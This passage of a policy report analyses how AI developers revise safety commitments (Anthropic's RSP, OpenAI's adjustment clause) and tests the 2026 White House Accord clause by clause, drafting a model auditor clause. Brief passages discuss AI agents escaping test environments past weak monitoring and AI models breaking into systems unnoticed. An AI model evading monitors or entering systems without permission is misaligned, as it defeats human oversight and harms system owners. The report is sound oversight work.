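The collective action argument is less satisfactory, because any developer can make it. If five companies each refuse to pause because the other four would continue, nobody pauses. In response, Anthropic promises to delay if all its close competitors can show they have contained the risk. But it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether this condition holds. Embedded evaluators could supply some of that information.

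### What the new reports add

The new risk reports must cover missed safety goals, changes in safeguards and decisions to use certain powerful models internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals' models are already dangerous, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs, which the old footnote did not require. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must then approve the report.

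Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a model capable of greatly accelerating AI research and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The company's leaders, its board or the trust decide whether the omissions are that serious. In April 2026 Anthropic authorized the trust to request a review at other times and to approve the reviewers.

Version 3.4, of July 2026, tightened one requirement and loosened another. Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public reports, but it has to show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular security clearance.

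These reporting duties make the policy easier to check but less protective. Anyone can see whether a report is late, but outsiders could rarely tell whether the old rules required a pause. However, the company can publish every report on time and still release a model that those rules would have stopped.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework keeps its main commitment but states an exception in advance. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

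The public acknowledgement is easy to check, but the other conditions depend on OpenAI's judgement. The clause sets no notice period and names no outsider to verify the comparison with the rival.

Requiring a company to stay more protective than a rival is also a weak limit when the rival is careless. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a competitor releases a similar model that blocks 60 per cent. If OpenAI's safeguards dropped to 61 per cent, they would still be more protective than the competitor's, but they would let through 39 times as many dangerous requests as before. The condition about overall risk should prevent such a large drop. But if several companies had the same clause, each could argue that its own reduction added little to the existing danger, even though the reductions together could add a great deal.

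This limit is still better than Anthropic's old footnote, which set no minimum. OpenAI could strengthen the clause by having an outside body confirm the rival's safeguards and by making each adjustment expire after six months unless the company justifies it again.

### Successive targets under the Paris Agreement

Countries set new climate targets every five years under the Paris Agreement, and each one "will represent a progression" beyond the last. Britain's target, for example, rises from a 68 per cent cut in emissions by 2030 to an 81 per cent cut by 2035. A country may also adjust its current target at any time to make it more ambitious.

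Under the Paris Agreement, no official reviewer can reject a weaker target, and a country can weaken its target without changing the headline percentage. In 2020 Brazil kept its target of a 43 per cent cut from 2005 levels by 2030, but raised its estimate of 2005 emissions from about 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes. This raised the emissions it could release in 2030 from about 1.2 to 1.6 billion tonnes. Better data may justify a new baseline, but Brazil would have needed a cut of about 57 per cent to keep the target equally demanding. It restored the original level in 2023, after much criticism.

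An AI company could weaken a commitment by redefining a danger threshold without changing the safeguard attached to it. Reviewers should therefore compare what the old and new texts would require for the same model.

A rule that commitments may only become stricter gives a company a reason to start with weak ones, and it could keep a useless test in place. A presumption against weakening would work better. The company could still weaken a commitment, but it would have to label the change as a weakening and explain it.

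The Paris Agreement also slows withdrawal. A country must wait three years after the agreement takes effect for it before giving notice, and its exit takes effect at least a year after the notice. The United States gave notice on 4 November 2019, left a year later, rejoined in 2021, gave notice again in January 2025 and left again in January 2026. As with Canada's exit from Kyoto, the notice period did not prevent withdrawal, but it gave other governments time to respond while the old obligations still applied. A year's notice would be very long for an AI company, which may release several models in that time.

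### Rules for changing a promise

A public version history is the easiest safeguard to provide. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy since 2023 and offers marked-up comparisons for five of them. It lists no comparison for version 3.0, the biggest change, and only describes it in the changelog as a "comprehensive rewrite" with a link to an explanation. After a rewrite, readers most need a table showing what happened to each earlier commitment.

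Advance notice gives outsiders a chance to object before a weaker rule applies. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so any notice lasted only hours. The company's previous rule required it to publish changes before they took effect but set no minimum notice period. Sixty days' notice would be reasonable before a company weakens or withdraws a commitment. Corrections and stronger safeguards could take effect immediately.

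The company should give a reason for each promise it weakens. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it was frank about what had not worked but did not mention the pause commitment. Karnofsky was more direct in his own essay, where he said the biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause.

Anthropic has also promised to try not to lower its safety goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This is a good principle, but outsiders cannot easily check a company's motive. They could learn more if a company that lowered a goal had to state whether it had been on course to meet it.

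Outside comment would test a company's reasons for changing a commitment. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust, but the policy gives the public no chance to comment first. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability with three requirements: people can see what the governed party does, a competent body can demand its reasons, and that body can impose consequences. A comment period with published replies would help with the first two but not the third, so a company could answer every objection without changing its plans.

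Finally, reviewers should judge conduct by the text in force at the time, so that a later rewrite cannot excuse an earlier failure.

### A change one week before a release

Companies sometimes change a rule shortly before it matters. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4 under the narrowed standard. It explained that the main threat was many users getting around a model's safeguards, not theft by a few employees. Outsiders could not tell from this whether Anthropic would have met the wider standard.

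In a hypothetical case, a company promises that outside organisations will test each new model for 20 working days before release. On 8 June it cuts this to five days, and on 15 June it releases a model that the testers have had for eight days. If the new text applies at once, the company has kept its promise. The table shows what the five rules would change.

| Rule | Effect in the hypothetical case |
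|---|---|
| Public version history | Anyone can see that the company cut the testing period a week before the release |
| Sixty days' notice | The new text takes effect on 7 August, so the old one governs the release |
| Stated reasons | The company must explain why five days are enough, and whether it could have met the old rule |
| Outside comment | The testers can describe what they had no time to examine |
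| Judgement by the text in force | The company records a shortfall of 12 working days |

The company could wait until 7 August and release the model under the new rule, but by then it would have had more than 40 working days, enough to complete the original test twice. A notice period should therefore last longer than the promised action takes, so that a company gains little by changing the rule to avoid the action.

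A company might have a good reason to release a model earlier than its commitment allows, such as an urgent security flaw in the previous model. It could then release the new model, report the shortfall and explain it. Where nobody is liable for shortfalls, the company would face no penalty for doing so and would have little need to rewrite the commitment in a hurry.

Laws such as California's SB 53 change large developers' incentives by penalising them for breaking their own frameworks. SB 53 lets a developer publish a change up to 30 days after making it, so a developer about to miss a commitment may prefer to rewrite it, unless its framework requires notice before a weaker rule takes effect.

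## The White House Accord of 2026, tested clause by clause

Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. None of the agreed dates had arrived by early December, so it is too early to say whether any company has met or missed one.

### What the companies signed

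The Accord fills one page, followed by a page of signatures. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Infosecurity Magazine, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 promises, are not on that list.

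Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of "controls and audits".

- Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as their developers want, during training and deployment. They cover "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
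- An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They add that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

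The second and third layers both test whether controls work "as intended", and each company decides what it intends. A company might design its monitoring to review 1 per cent of what its AI agents do. If it does review 1 per cent, an honest auditor would have to report that the monitoring works as intended, even if that is far too little to catch an escape. Responsible Care's auditors had the same problem when they certified management systems without any limit on pollution.

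The part about hacking is more demanding because it describes a result. An outsider might discover a violation, since the owner of a hacked system may notice the intrusion. But PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that some organisations whose systems AI models broke into this summer never noticed.

How firmly the companies promised any of this is debatable. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment for security risks, objects that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Government lawyers would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, the negotiator argues, because nobody could prove them false. The negotiator found a firm "will" only in the promise to hold regular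 meetings. This is slightly too harsh, because the companies also write that they "are committed to doing this", but the September text set no date for adopting any of the layers.

The text also does not require companies to publish audit results, as PYMNTS notes. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the government does not appoint a common auditor, so each company can pick its own. Companies can use different testing methods, so two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about similar controls. The text states no consequence for a company that ignores the Accord.

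### The dates set in December

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in October, met the companies on 3 December. The White House's statement about the meeting, quoted by CNA (2026), uses three different verbs for the companies' promises. They "agreed" to do three things by 31 December: form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They "committed" to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. But they promised only that they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review their compliance with the Accord.

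A company that agreed to hire an auditor by 1 January has broken its promise if it has not done so, whereas a company that only aimed to hold a committee meeting can say that it tried. That meeting is the only dated step in which anyone would review whether the company was following the Accord, and "aim" is the weakest verb used for any of the steps.

Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, applies "will aim" to all the measures, but in the words CNA quotes, the phrase covers only the committee meeting. Faisal says the companies' roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity are also due by 31 December. The companies have no deadline for completing an audit or fully implementing the safeguards.

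The December wording also changed the auditor's job. In September the companies promised to "partner with" an independent auditor or evaluator who would assess their controls. In December they agreed to "hire" an external auditor "to monitor model safety", which an auditor could do by testing models without looking at the controls. METR works inside Anthropic without payment, so it might satisfy the September wording but not the December wording. Accenture is clearly hired, but its business ties to Anthropic make its independence doubtful. OpenAI could argue that it had already met the deadline through its agreements with evaluators in November, before the deadline was set.

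Musk signed for xAI, but the December statement names SpaceX instead. Neither text settles which company's board has to form the committee.

The table sets out what would settle each clause.

| Clause | Objective | Date | Evidence that would settle it | Who can see the evidence | What follows a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models and stop them entering systems in unintended ways | Agreed: announce a process by 31 December 2026. Committed: minimum standards by 31 January 2027. Working controls: no date | The announcement, the standards, and logs and tests of the controls | Anyone can see the announcement; the company decides who sees the rest | The internal team should see that the company fixes faulty controls; no penalty |
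| Internal team | Check the controls | Agreed: 31 December 2026 | Names of the staff and their written duties | The company | Nothing stated |
| Outside auditor | Assess the controls independently | Agreed: hire by 31 December 2026. Finished assessment: no date | The signed contract and the auditor's report | The company and the auditor | The board committee should see that the company fixes problems the auditor finds; nothing stated if the company hires nobody |
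| Board committee | Oversee the other layers | Will aim: meet by 31 January 2027 | Minutes, and the members' ties to the company | The board | Nothing stated |
| Regular meetings | Set shared standards | None | Dates of meetings and the standards themselves | The companies that attend | Nothing stated |

Only the announcement about internal controls has to produce public evidence. A company doesn't have to show outsiders whether it met any of the other deadlines, so it could miss one without disclosing it.

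The task force could reduce this problem by asking companies whether they met the agreed dates. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the Accord. The task force's leaders have also warned AI companies that late notification of incidents and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". They adopted their charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the agreed dates, so the task force would be well placed to publish a list of which companies had met them, although the Accord doesn't require it to.

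Faisal reports that officials will now deal with the signatories through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. This saves officials from writing to six companies, but if the forum replied that "the signatories have hired auditors", the public could not tell whether one had hired a much weaker auditor than the rest. European car makers could hide behind their industry's average in the same way.

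### The dispute over self-policing

Trump calls the Accord "morally binding" and praises its "self-policing". He has rejected calls to slow AI development because he thinks the United States must keep its lead over China. Kumari quotes him saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." On this view, companies get better safeguards without waiting for a regulator's permission.

Zuckerberg made the signatories' case in a post that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to several layers of audits and reviews, which he called a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Making the audits public would make that confidence easier to justify.

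David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, argues that existing law would punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates reply that such laws apply only after the damage, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. Their reply is incomplete, because fear of a lawsuit can make a company careful beforehand. But injured people have to prove what the company did wrong, and a secret audit does not help them until a court orders the company to hand it over.

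A better argument for self-policing is that nobody yet knows the best way to audit an AI company. The signatories have promised to update their standards as models improve, which they could do faster than Congress could amend a law. This is a good reason to leave the testing method open, but not to let companies choose their own auditors or keep the results private.

Most critics wrote before the companies had agreed on any dates. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the companies could define safety on their own terms and faced no consequences for breaches. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert, noted that nobody had defined "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or proposed a way to measure them. The psychologist Gary Marcus complained that the Accord does not mention slowing development, which several AI companies' leaders had endorsed two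 weeks earlier. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports all three criticisms. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, likewise objects that companies may set the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The December dates answer only a small part of these objections. Outsiders now know when each company should have an auditor, but not what the auditor will examine. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. That is fair, because officials who set a date publicly will find it harder to ignore a company that misses it.

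Other critics focused on the auditors. The congressman Ro Khanna welcomed them but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' leaders. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited assurance services, so it would gain from a rule that only accredited firms could do the work. But the question is a good one, because a company could meet the December deadline with an auditor that had never examined an AI model.

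The promise to set joint standards carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Cautious lawyers may therefore keep the standards vague. It also notes that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which shares many of the Accord's ideas, including independent outside evaluation. Legislators could use the Accord as a model, or they could use it as an excuse to delay, as may have happened in Europe with the car makers' agreement.

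### A specimen auditor clause

The clause below is this report's own draft, and no company has accepted it. It keeps the Accord's deadline for hiring an auditor and adds the parts of a checkable objective that the December wording lacks.

> **Objective.** By 31 December 2026 the company will sign a contract with an outside auditor. The auditor will assess whether the company's controls stop its models from entering computer systems without permission and from helping users make biological or chemical weapons. The contract will cover every general-purpose model that the company or its subsidiaries train or use, including models that only staff use. An existing contract counts if it meets these terms. The company may not own the auditor, provide more than 10 per cent of its income or have other business with it. The auditor will choose the tests, publish the pass marks before it begins, finish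 its first assessment by 30 June 2027 and repeat it every year. From the second year, a named outside body will draw the auditor at random from an approved list. **Report.** By 15 January 2027 the company will publish the contract with prices removed. A named senior official will sign a statement that marks each requirement then due as "done", "partly done" or "not done". Within 30 days of finishing an assessment, the auditor will publish which controls passed and which failed, without needing the company's approval. The company may ask the auditor to remove details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, and the auditor will mark each removal. If news of a failure would help an attacker, the auditor may withhold it for up to 45 days while the company fixes the problem. **Access.** The auditor will have at least as much access to models, code, logs and records as the company's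 own checking team, and may speak privately with any employee. The auditor will publish a list of the requests that the company refused. If the company ends the contract early, the auditor may publish its findings so far. **Response to failure.** If the company misses a requirement, it will publish the reason within 10 working days, with the remaining steps and a new date no more than 60 days after the first. If a control fails, the company will publish a dated plan for fixing it, and the auditor will test it again. The outside body will settle disputes about whether the company has met this clause. If the company misses a second date, the outside body will investigate and publish its findings. The company owes no payment or other penalty for a shortfall.

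The random draw starts in the second year because nobody could set up a list of auditors in the four weeks between 3 and 31 December. California's new process for validating AI auditors, which Crowell & Moring mention, might eventually supply the list. The outside body is harder to find. The signatories would have to agree on one, and the task force is a poor candidate because it is temporary and belongs to an administration that wants the Accord to look successful.

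Pass marks deal with the problem of controls that work "as intended" but achieve little. The auditor would test the 1 per cent monitoring system against a standard the company had not set. An auditor could still set the pass mark too low, but other experts could see it and criticise it.

### Three cases

Suppose a company signs a contract on 20 December that lets the auditor read its safety policies and use its public chatbot, but not see its logs or unreleased models. Under the December wording, the company has hired an external auditor on time. Under the specimen, it would have to publish the contract by 15 January, and its official would have to mark the access requirement "not done" or sign a false statement. If the contract promised full access and the company then refused the auditor's requests, the auditor would list the refusals.

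The specimen ties the auditor's access to that of the company's own checking team, so the company could restrict the auditor by giving the team very little access. Private interviews offer some protection, since an engineer could mention a log that neither the team nor the auditor had seen.

In the second case, the auditor has full access and stages 100 attempts by AI agents to leave a test environment. The company's monitoring catches only 70 of them, well short of the pass mark. Under the Accord, the auditor would report this to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. The company would not have to tell anyone else, and could advertise that it had an independent auditor while the problem remained.

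Under the specimen, the auditor would publish the failure within 30 days of finishing the assessment, or within 75 if it used the full delay. It could leave out how the 30 agents got through. The company could still pressure the auditor in the first year, when it chooses whom to hire. An auditor who wants work from the other five companies may hesitate to publish a harsh report. The random draw would remove much of that pressure later.

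In the third case, the company's chosen auditor withdraws on 18 December after learning that its parent firm is negotiating a large deal with the company. No suitable replacement can sign by 31 December. Under the December wording, the company would miss the deadline with no agreed way to explain why, so it may be tempted to hire any firm that will sign.

The specimen gives the company the better option of reporting "not done" by 15 January, explaining why and setting a new date no later than 1 March. The record would still show a shortfall, because the company had no contract on the promised date, but readers could take the reason into account. If the company missed the second date too, the outside body would investigate, so it could not keep offering unchecked excuses. A fine for missing the first date would have punished the company for refusing an auditor with a conflict of interest.
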